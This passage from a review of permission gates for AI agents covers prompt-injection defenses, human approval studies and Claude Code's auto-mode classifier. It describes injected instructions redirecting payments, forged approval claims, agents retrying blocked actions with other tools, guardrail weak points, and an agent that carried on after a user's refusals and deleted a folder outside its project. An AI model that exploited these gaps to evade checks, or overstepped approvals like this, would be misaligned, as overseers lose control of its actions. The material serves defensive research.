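The policy in these tests also wouldn't enforce the company's rule about raw invoice rows. A tool that sends data out may run if every recipient is allowed to read the data, or if the agent decided on the call using only trusted information. Once Ana has endorsed the supplier's email, her session counts as trusted, so the agent may send Dana the totals without another prompt, but it may also send her the raw rows. The policy is meant to stop attackers from influencing what the agent sends out, and it doesn't stop the agent from attaching the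 wrong file by mistake.

### Telling the agent why

Explaining the block is a simpler way to help an agent recover. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. The agent finds a note that an attacker, Eve, planted in Alice's transaction history, telling the agent to pay Eve instead. MetaPermit blocks the payment to Eve and tells the agent that the recipient doesn't match the user's request. The agent then pays Bob.

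MetaPermit reaches its decision in two steps. A language model answers five fixed questions about the call:

- Does the user want an action or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Is the action risky?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Do the arguments fit the request?

A fixed list of rules then turns the answers into a decision. For example, the rules deny a call if its arguments don't fit, even if the tool suits the goal well.

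Ma and colleagues tested the explanations on 70 attack cases chosen because they lead to denials. They ran each case with the full reason, with a bare statement that the call was denied, and with no message.

| Message to the agent | All tasks completed | Tasks completed after a denial | Denied runs with a further denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason for the denial | 60.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| "Denied", with no reason | 52.9% | 32.5% | 70.0% |
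| Nothing | 50.0% | 34.9% | 76.7% |

Telling the agent only that an action was denied helped it recover about as much as telling it nothing, while giving the reason helped noticeably. With 70 cases, the size of the benefit is uncertain. No attack succeeded when the agent received the reason, so the explanations didn't help the attackers here. Even with a reason, half of the denied runs failed, and more than half were denied again.

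The explanation can't help if the denial itself is a mistake. On AgentDojo, MetaPermit lowered MiniMax-M2.7's task completion rate by less than three percentage points. Completion fell much more on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which third-party text sometimes contains instructions the agent should follow. With Qwen3-235B, it fell from 69% to 19% on software tasks and from 45% to 9% on shopping tasks. MetaPermit treats a value that appears only in retrieved text as suspect unless the request needs it, which probably explains many of these failures.

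The five answers also vary from one attempt to the next. When Ma and colleagues put each of 50 calls to MetaPermit 20 times, only 42% of the calls received the same decision every time. A model that answered just "allow" or "deny" was less consistent, giving the same decision every time for 32%. A harmless call that was blocked may therefore succeed if it is retried unchanged. A harmful call might too, although none of 95 malicious calls got through in a test where the injected text contained the rules and instructions on which answers to give.

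### Guiding the agent before it is blocked

An explanation given with a block can come too late. For example, a telecom company may require its agent to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and check the result before changing anything on the account. A guardrail that checks only account changes won't detect a skipped diagnosis until the end of the conversation.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns the written policy into a graph of steps. Before each reply to the customer, a second language model, the verifier, reads the conversation and finds the first step that the agent hasn't completed. It then gives the agent its next instruction. A tool that changes the account becomes available only when the agent reaches the step that authorizes it. The customer's word is enough for choices and consent, but a tool must confirm facts such as eligibility.

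The researchers tested this approach with GPT-5.4 on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, and counted a task as a success only if the agent got it right in all four attempts. They compared the approach with PolicyGuard, which checks each change when the agent proposes it and explains any block.

| Customer service for | No guardrail | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
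| A shop | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| A telecom company | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Nearly all of the advantage over PolicyGuard is in telecom, where about half of the policy's requirements must be met in a set order. For the airline and the shop, less than 5% of requirements are ordered this way, and explaining a block when it happens works almost as well.

On tasks where the agent should make a permitted change, consistent success rose from 4.2% to 54.9%, so the telecom gain didn't come only from refusing more requests. Tracking the agent's position also mattered. In a smaller test with 40 telecom tasks, PolicyGuide succeeded on 67.5%, but success fell to 32.5% when Kang and colleagues removed the verifier and put the same graph in the agent's own instructions.

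PolicyGuide is a weaker barrier than PolicyGuard. It removes the first unauthorized change the agent proposes and sends guidance, but then stops intercepting calls until the customer's next message, so an agent that ignores the guidance and immediately repeats the call will get through. On airline tasks where the agent should refuse, PolicyGuide succeeded consistently on 91.7% and PolicyGuard on all of them. A company that needs to enforce its rules even when the agent has been manipulated would have to add a check that stays on after the first intervention.

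### Approvals that already exist

Sometimes the permission the agent needs is already on file. Network engineers usually get approval before changing a device's configuration, and the record names the device, the change and the permitted hours. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a gate could use these records to let approved changes through while blocking changes that an attacker merely claimed were approved.

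The attacks put false claims in tickets, logs and chat messages, such as that a manager had signed off on a change or that an emergency procedure applied. The gate ignores this text and checks the official record. It allows the change only if the approval is active, the current time is within the permitted hours, a change request number exists, and the tool, device and configuration all match. Otherwise, it runs a harmless diagnostic step, such as fetching logs, so that the investigation can continue.

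Three small models each faced 80 attack scenarios and 10 approved changes:

| Guardrail | Unsafe actions in 240 attack runs | Approved changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 30 of 30 |
| Block every configuration change | 12 | 0 of 30 |
| Check the approval record | 0 | 30 of 30 |

The blanket block would have looked nearly as good as the gate in a test with only attacks. It missed 12 unsafe actions, all requests for sensitive information about the network's layout, because those requests don't use the blocked tool.

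Shayoni and colleagues then altered the approval records. The gate allowed all 10 changes with a valid record and blocked all 90 whose record had at least one wrong detail, such as a different device or an expired time window.

The clean results are partly due to the test's design. None of the attack scenarios had a valid approval on file, and the researchers assumed that attackers couldn't alter the records. The test shows that the gate applies its conditions correctly, but not that a company's records would be accurate enough to rely on. An out-of-date record would produce a false block, and a forged one would let an attack through. Each scenario covers a single action, so the test doesn't include an agent that reads something harmful while gathering evidence and acts on it later.

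### Recognizing a repeated attempt

Any design that encourages an agent to try again after a block also gives a manipulated agent another chance to do harm. If a guardrail blocks a command that deletes a password file, the agent might reword the command, split it into smaller steps or use a different tool. A guardrail that checks each call separately may not detect that the new calls are part of the same attempt.

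*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records what each denied call would have done and to what. It compares later calls in the session with this record, so after a file deletion is denied, it can detect an attempt to delete the same file with a different tool. It applies the operator's chosen response to confident matches and sends doubtful ones to a reviewing model that can gather evidence but can't change anything.

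ClawSentry was tested on coding agents with third-party add-ons that contained hidden instructions. With Codex running GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 39.55% to 2.61%, while the task completion rate barely changed, from 83.78% to 83.05%. These figures cover the whole system, which also inspects each add-on before its first use, so they don't isolate the effect of the memory.

A memory of this kind could interfere with legitimate recovery. Suppose the guardrail blocks Ana's email because the release ticket is missing. The agent files the ticket, then proposes an email with the same effect and recipient. The guardrail should allow this email, because the reason for the denial no longer applies. It therefore has to record why it denied a call as well as what the call would have done. APPA avoids the problem by rechecking every condition on each attempt, but it cannot detect that a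 different tool would have the same harmful effect unless someone has described that tool accurately.

### What each design trusts and when it asks a person

The completion rates above come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The designs can still be compared by what has to be right for the protection to hold and by when a person has to decide.

| Design | What has to be right | When a person decides |
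|---|---|---|
| APPA | Labels, tool descriptions, data-transforming programs and mandates | When a call needs a ruling and the authority is a person |
| FIDES | Labels, rules and tool code | When a call breaks a rule and the product offers approval |
| Prudentia | The same, plus each decision to endorse data | Once per endorsed item, or once per call that breaks a rule |
| MetaPermit | The model's answers to the five questions | When the agent has to ask what the user meant |
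| PolicyGuide | The graph, the verifier and the agent's cooperation | When the policy requires the customer's choice or consent |
| NetInjectBench's gate | The approval records | Before the task, when someone approves the change |
| ClawSentry | Its rules, its reviewing models and its matching of repeated attempts | When the operator's settings call for it |

FIDES and the NetInjectBench gate make their final decisions without a model's judgment, and so does APPA unless a company appoints a model as one of its authorities. All three use labels or records that someone has to maintain. MetaPermit and PolicyGuide need less of this maintenance for each task, but they rely on a model to interpret the situation.

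Only Kolluri and colleagues reported the number of approvals as a main result. The Bench-Corp results include completed tasks and successful attacks but not the number of rulings involved, so they don't show whether APPA would avoid many prompts in a real office. Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue to later work.

A monthly report like Ana's would need a new ruling every month. An approved program that produces the totals needs checking only once, but a company can't prepare one for a release it didn't foresee.

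## Studies of people deciding whether to allow a blocked action

Most studies in this area test how people answer general approval prompts, where an agent asks before it acts and the participant isn't told that a rule blocked the action. Tests of overrides tend not to have a person making the decision. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), for example, a control system for agents such as robots blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, but the experiment assigned approvals at random. The paper leaves the quality of human decisions to later work.

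Some findings about ordinary prompts should carry over to blocked calls. Ana needs the same information to tell a harmful email from a harmless one whether a rule blocked the email or the product asks her about every email. In both cases, answering many prompts is also likely to make her less attentive.

The approval rates may not carry over. A message that a call broke a rule could make people more careful. But someone whose work has stopped has a reason to approve the call, and after weeks of false blocks they may expect the message to be wrong. None of the studies below measures the net effect.

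### What the reviewer sees

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one version and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the proposed actions broke a restriction that the user had stated, as the email with raw invoice rows does.

The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. Another version added the exact arguments, such as the recipient and the filename. The log version also showed the user's original restriction and every earlier event in chronological order. The last version, called a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the action's result.

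For the harmful invoice run, the ledger quotes Ana's restriction at the top. Just above the buttons, it shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the auditor. It also highlights the two logged events that support this, so the reviewer can check them. It doesn't label the email a violation, because that would have given ledger users a fact that log users lacked.

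| Prompt | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| With restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

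Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. In two-thirds of the harmful cases, the harm depended on earlier steps, which neither the plain description nor the exact arguments showed. People could recognize these cases when the prompt also included the restriction and the log, but each decision took more than twice as long as with the plain prompt.

The benefit of organizing the same facts is less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference. They also didn't preregister their analysis. The evidence that the ledger saved time is slightly stronger. The estimated saving is about five seconds per decision,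 and the interval just excludes zero.

Reviewers also refused more harmless actions as the prompts became more detailed. Compared with the plain prompt, the ledger led to 37 fewer harmful approvals and seven fewer harmless ones. That is a good tradeoff when half of the requests are harmful, but it looks less favorable when almost all of them are harmless.

The ledger didn't help reviewers catch violations that arose from a dependency across several steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such actions with the ledger and seven of 30 with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain how invoice rows passed through a spreadsheet and a summary before they reached the report. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain step by step.

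Reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with any other version. Without that kind of help, people can be confident and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Those who missed a defect were often highly confident, in some cases because they had run only generic checks that couldn't have exposed it. The study looked at finished work rather than permissions, but it suggests that asking Ana whether she is sure wouldn't catch many of her mistakes.

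All the ledger's statements in the reviewer study were correct. In a product, the statements would come from a monitor that sometimes makes mistakes. A reviewer who relies on a confident but wrong statement might do worse than one who reads the log. Hossain and colleagues recommend a test with deliberately wrong statements to see whether reviewers notice the errors.

### Worked pass rates

These approval rates can go into the earlier formula for the share of harmful calls that get through, m + (1 − m)a. In the separate audit of the monitor by Hossain and colleagues, the gate missed 7 of 120 harmful calls, so m is 5.8%. The value of a is the share of harmful actions that reviewers approved with each prompt. With the plain prompt, for example:

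```
7/120 + (113/120) × 0.55 = 57.6%
```

The gate also blocked 7 of 120 harmless calls, so the same method gives the share of harmless calls that would stay blocked after people made their exceptions.

| Exceptions | Harmful calls that pass | Harmless calls that stay blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Plain prompt | 57.6% | 0.5% |
| Prompt with exact arguments | 46.6% | 0.6% |
| Prompt with restriction and log | 36.4% | 0.7% |
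| Ledger | 28.6% | 0.8% |

Exceptions remove most of the false blocks, but even with the best prompt, they let through about five times as many harmful calls as the gate alone.

The calculation combines two separate samples, so it illustrates the size of the effect but doesn't predict the results of a real system. The audit used scripted calls and no people. The volunteers reviewed all the harmful proposals in their set, including any the gate would have missed, without knowing whether a monitor had objected.

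If these rates held for the earlier example of 10,000 calls, 10 of them harmful, the gate would block about 592 calls. With the plain prompt, about six harmful calls would run and 49 harmless ones would stay blocked. With the ledger, about three harmful calls would run and 83 harmless ones would stay blocked. Stopping three more harmful calls is probably worth keeping 34 more harmless ones blocked if the harm is leaked payroll data, but it may not be if the harm is a misfiled calendar entry.

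At the median times in the study, answering 592 prompts would take about 2.7 hours with the plain prompt and 5.5 hours with the ledger. The volunteers read only 12. Someone with hundreds to answer, nearly all of them harmless, would probably read them less carefully, so the approval rate for harmful calls could be much higher in practice.

A company can reduce that number by offering exceptions for only some blocks. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the gate handle clear violations and sending people only the "unknown" cases, along with a note of what evidence is missing. In the audit, the monitor returned "unknown" for six harmful calls and two harmless ones. If people reviewed only these eight with the ledger, about 7.0% of harmful calls would pass, and 4.4% of harmless calls would stay blocked.

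This keeps nearly all of the gate's protection but removes few false blocks, because "unknown" verdicts are rare when records are complete. It could help more where logs have gaps, because blocking "unknown" verdicts stopped more harmless work in that condition.

### When dangerous requests are rare

A much larger test by Anthropic comes closer to ordinary work than the reviewer study, whose volunteers only had to judge requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

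Each of the 1,053 testers decided whether to allow one dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) refused. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each tool call in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed six that people refused. The other two numbers in this table come from subtraction.

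| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

In this test, 116 dangerous commands would have passed with the classifier alone, compared with 110 if the person had also needed to approve each command. Human review therefore added very little to the automated check.

The table also allows a rough estimate of what would happen if users could overrule the classifier. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that it blocked, or 85%. If they had answered the same way after a block, 916 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (87%) would have run, compared with 11% without exceptions. The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so the estimate doesn't combine separate samples. It assumes that a notice about the block wouldn't have changed any of their answers, which is probably too pessimistic.

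How people decide whether to allow a blocked action matters for Claude Code because its auto mode can return decisions to them. When the classifier blocks a call, Claude may look for a safer way to continue or ask the user for permission. If Claude can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

People also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would explain the decline, but testers who reached 50 prompts before the swap may also have been faster and less careful from the start. The classifier's block rate didn't change with session length.

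These results cover only dangerous commands. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%, so the test can't show whether auto mode or the testers would have blocked more harmless work. The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour the result, since it presented the test when it made auto mode the default for several of its plans.

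The testers refused 13.6% of dangerous requests, compared with 45% for the volunteers who saw the plain prompt in the reviewer study. The people and tasks were different, so the gap can't be attributed to a single cause, but it fits Axelsson's argument about rare events. The volunteers faced a harmful request in half of their decisions, while the testers faced only one in a whole session and had other work to do.

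Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, but in practice the text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative approval prompts like this played a part in 31 of the reports. In 80, the user had told the agent to run everything without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

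### What practitioners report about themselves

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests from coding agents. They interviewed 18 people, then surveyed 115 people about the patterns they had found. The questions about permissions were answered by 107 respondents, who could each report more than one habit.

| Reported habit | Share of 107 respondents |
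|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These figures describe what people believe or are willing to say about their behaviour. Nearly half say they read requests carefully, but the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The two groups are different, so this doesn't prove that the respondents are wrong about themselves. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher. They recruited respondents through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents.

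The answers are more useful as a guide to what people want to know before they decide. Two-thirds of respondents are less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task. More than 80% are more willing to grant one when the access has clear limits or the agent works in an isolated environment. Majorities say they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%).

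Reversibility also affects the decision. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether the user can undo an action and how. A prompt about Ana's email would then state that she can't recall the file once Dana has it.

The same interviewee also refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Eventually the agent stopped asking and carried on with the work, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach was consistent with the earlier refusals. A person who says no may mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this by any method", and most prompts have one button for both. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose which they mean.

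Interviewees often approved requests because they were tired, familiar with the prompt or short of time. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore treat fatigue as a preference. If Ana allows ten emails to Dana on a busy afternoon, that isn't good evidence that she wants the agent to send the next one without asking.

### Rules that users write in advance

People might make better decisions if they set their limits before the work begins, when they aren't under pressure from a deadline or a half-finished task. Ting Yan tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and purchases.

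The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were what Yan calls overreach, meaning that they went beyond anything the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Each participant used one of three designs:

- In per-action approval, the participant answered a prompt for every action.
- In model review, a model had already allowed eight actions, and the participant decided the other ten, which included all the overreach.
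- In the rules design, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
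| Model review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Users' own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

Writing their own rules gave participants fewer prompts but less protection. After adjustment, participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time, because participants had to set them first. Nearly all the required actions went ahead under each design.

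The rules protected so little because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions in total:

| Rule that applied | Actions | Executed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133, after the user approved | 66, after the user refused |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
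| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, users had therefore approved 133 at the prompt. Broad permissions set in advance accounted for only 15.

The four categories were coarse, which partly explains the preference for "ask". A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted, and an "allow" rule would have let the assistant buy a lounge pass. But this doesn't explain the choices about private information. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without hindering the task. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, and 23 chose "ask". Participants didn't know what would happen that day, so it was reasonable to keep the choice open.

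Participants with their own rules were also more likely to approve an overreach action when asked. They approved 66.8% of these requests, compared with 40.3% under per-action approval and 46.1% under model review. The pattern held for all seven actions, including these four:

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Model review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
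| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this gap comes from selection. People who chose "never" for private information didn't see the prompt about private messages, so those who did see it were probably more willing to share. But selection can't explain the whole gap. Among all overreach actions, including those a rule settled, the share that ran was 60% under users' own rules, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Having written a rule may have made people feel safer about what came next, but Yan's study can't confirm this because participants weren't asked.

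Only the first participants were assigned to groups at random, and Yan later recruited more people for the rules design alone. Among the 94 people from the random phase, the gap between the rules design and per-action approval was 25.0 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result. But only 16 people in that sample had written rules, and the interval runs from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

Overreach is also broader than harm. The simulation used no real money or data, and some participants may have thought $12 for travel insurance was a sensible suggestion. Their approval rate therefore shouldn't be used as the value of a in the pass-rate formula. It does show that people often let an agent extend its task when each extension looks small and useful.

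Participants reported about as much control under their own rules as under the other designs, even though their rules blocked less. A company that judged the designs by how much control people felt would have missed this problem.

Yan proposes one-time exceptions for unusual cases, so that people don't have to choose between a fixed rule and being asked every time. The study didn't test them. A "never" rule with exceptions might work better than "ask", because the agent would stop by default. But it could work much like "ask" if every block produced a prompt with an "allow once" button.

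### Reusing an approval within limits

Narrower rules might spare users from choosing between approving each call and granting a broad permission. In many products, "always allow" covers a whole tool, so choosing it for a search of one sales folder also allows later searches of the entire home directory. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which reuses an approval only for calls that stay within the limits the user accepted. It works with tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software.

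ConLeash describes each call by four properties, which together form its boundary:

```
(input location, output location, sensitivity, effects)
```

When an agent reads an ordinary project file, for example, the input location is the file, the output location is the agent's context, the sensitivity is "not sensitive" and the only effect is "read". Locations are ordered from narrow to wide, such as an exact file, its parent folder and the local disk. A saved approval covers a new call only if it is at least as wide as the call in all four properties. Permission to read a folder doesn't cover deleting from it, because deletion is a different effect.

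When the agent proposes a call, ConLeash works as follows:

1. A language model translates the call into the four properties.
2. A fixed program finds the saved rules that cover the call and keeps the most specific ones. If these agree, it allows or blocks the call accordingly.
3. If no rule covers the call, or the most specific rules disagree, ConLeash asks the user. The prompt offers several widths of permission, such as this file, this folder or the whole project.
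4. If the user allows the call, ConLeash runs it and records where any sensitive data went.
5. ConLeash saves a lasting answer as a rule at the width the user chose.

ConLeash also lets users state absolute limits in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. A model converts these limits into formal rules that no later approval can override. If the agent compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive, ConLeash uses its record of where the data went to connect the archive to the original file and block the email.

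In the invoice task, Ana could approve sending report.csv to Dana for the rest of the audit. ConLeash would ask again if the agent chose another recipient or file. But ConLeash treats the totals and the raw rows as equally sensitive, so an agent could overwrite report.csv with the rows and send them to Dana without asking Ana again.

### How well ConLeash keeps to its limits

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 scripted tasks with 3,538 calls. It made the right decision on 98.2% of the calls and caught every call that went beyond an earlier approval. It was less reliable with users' absolute limits, missing 15 of 356 violations. Some of these limits depended on distinctions that its rule language can't express, such as whether a calendar guest works for the company.

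False alarms added up over longer tasks. In harmless tasks that used tools from several servers, ConLeash decided 97.8% of calls correctly, but only 85% of the tasks ran without an error. The errors usually came from the translation step, where the model sometimes gave a call a stricter description than an earlier, similar one. The saved approval then didn't cover the new call, and the user saw an unnecessary prompt.

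A language model generated the tasks, and Li and colleagues worked out the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own approval process, so these scores partly measure the program's consistency with that process. The test shows that ConLeash applies its boundaries well, but not that the boundaries match what people care about.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Of the 1,435 tool calls, 291 crossed a boundary by their definition. ConLeash flagged 278 of those 291, Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, and an "always allow" permission for the whole tool flagged none.

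Auto mode's low figure doesn't contradict its 89% in Anthropic's test, because the two tests measure different things. Auto mode checks whether a command is dangerous in itself, while ConLeash checks whether it goes beyond what the user has already approved. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed this as an ordinary file operation, and ConLeash flagged it. Many of the other actions that went beyond the user's approval may have been harmless. Correct detections alone would have shown a user between five and six prompts per session, and an unknown share of those would have been about calls that the task needed.

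### The 16-person study

Li and colleagues then compared ConLeash with ordinary tool-wide permissions in a study of 16 people who had used AI assistants. Each person worked through three recorded tasks with each design. In four of the six tasks in the pool, the agent began with what the user requested and then went further. In one, it posted a summary to the right Slack channel and then sent confidential data to others.

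With ConLeash, participants granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% under tool-wide permissions. Existing approvals covered 41.9% of the tool calls, which ran without a prompt. Participants found ConLeash less disruptive and felt more confident that the agent would stay within what they had intended. Fifteen of the 16 preferred it, and one had no preference.

In three further tasks, participants wrote their own absolute limits for a live agent. ConLeash converted and enforced 45 of the 48 limits correctly. The other three were vague, such as an instruction not to touch someone's photos.

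The increase in lasting permissions reduces the number of prompts, which may leave people with more attention for the remaining ones. But it also increases the share of calls that run on an earlier decision (s in the earlier formula). ConLeash limits the safety risk to harmful calls that fit within an approved boundary, such as overwriting report.csv. Participants with tool-wide permissions mostly allowed calls once, so they created fewer lasting permissions.

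The 16 participants may not have behaved as they do at work. Before the study, 13 said they use "always allow" just to make prompts stop, and only three said they read prompts carefully. But during the study, in sessions that a researcher moderated by video call, they rarely chose the tool-wide "always allow". The comparison may therefore understate how much broad permission people grant in ordinary use, and so understate ConLeash's advantage.

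The reported results cover which permissions participants chose, how many prompts they avoided and how they felt, but not how often they refused when the agent went too far. ConLeash prompted them in those cases, but whether the action went ahead depended on their answer. All 16 participants said they would trust ConLeash over a model reviewer if ConLeash prompted them about a call that the reviewer rated safe. In Anthropic's test, asking a person stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

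## Records from systems in use

Product logs record what people do when their own work is at stake, which a study with volunteers or paid testers can't fully reproduce. But nobody has marked which logged calls were harmful, so readers of the logs can't tell sensible approvals from careless ones.

### How often users approve prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Anthropic didn't explain how it counted the prompts either time, so the rise could mean that users became less careful, that newer models proposed fewer bad commands, or that the samples differed.

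A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything, because nearly everything an agent proposes is harmless. With p again as the share of requests that are harmful, and h and a as the shares of harmless and harmful requests that people approve, the overall approval share is:

```
(1 − p)h + p·a
```

If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, approving all ten instead of refusing them raises a person's approval share by only a tenth of a percentage point. The 97% therefore mostly measures h and is almost no help in estimating a, which matters more for safety.

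The refusals are also hard to interpret. At a 97% approval rate, users refuse 300 of 10,000 requests. If only 10 of the requests are harmful, users refuse at least 290 harmless ones, perhaps because they want the agent to try something else.

Anthropic suspects that many users approve permission requests by reflex, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. That comparison is weak evidence, because a plan contains many choices and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. Anthropic's test with planted commands is better evidence of inattention, because every planted command was dangerous and testers refused only 13.6% of them.

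Approval shares also exclude calls that users have already allowed. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% with rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any Python program and so almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, a harmful call may run without a prompt, so reading prompts carefully may not catch it.

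### How auto mode makes a decision

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March as a research preview for one plan. Anthropic made it the default on several plans from 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, and if a project's own settings file is set to bypass permissions, Claude Code starts the session with manual approvals instead. A downloaded project therefore can't switch off the checks for whoever opens it.

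Auto mode combines fixed rules with a model. A tool call goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own permission rules and a built-in list of tools that can't change anything, such as file search.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review those through version control.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier.

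While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores any allow rule that permits arbitrary code, such as the Python rule above. Otherwise, the commands most able to cause damage would skip the classifier. Narrower rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply.

The classifier applies more than twenty block rules and a short list of exceptions. For example, it blocks code pushed straight to a project's main branch but allows a push to the session's working branch. It then checks what the user asked for, interpreting requests narrowly, so "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them.

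It decides in two stages. The first is a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If the first stage flags a call, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. In March, Anthropic reported these error rates:

| Test set | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% of harmless calls blocked | 0.4% blocked |
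| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorized | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage makes the gate usable for long tasks. If errors were independent, a harmless task of 50 calls would have about a 99% chance of at least one false block at the first stage's 8.5% rate, but about an 18% chance at the full process's 0.4% rate. However, the full process misses more than twice as many harmful actions as the first stage alone. Because the sample has only 52 real cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%.

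In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence of consent. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

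### What happens after a denial

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says a false block usually results in one retry. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns the decision to the user, or ends the process if it is running unattended. A run of false blocks could therefore stop an overnight job early, leaving the rest of the work undone.

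The user can approve many blocked actions. Others, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, are "hard denies", which the classifier should never allow, even at the user's request. To get past a hard deny, the user has to run the command by hand, which is close to a one-time exception, or leave auto mode, which is more like switching the rule off.

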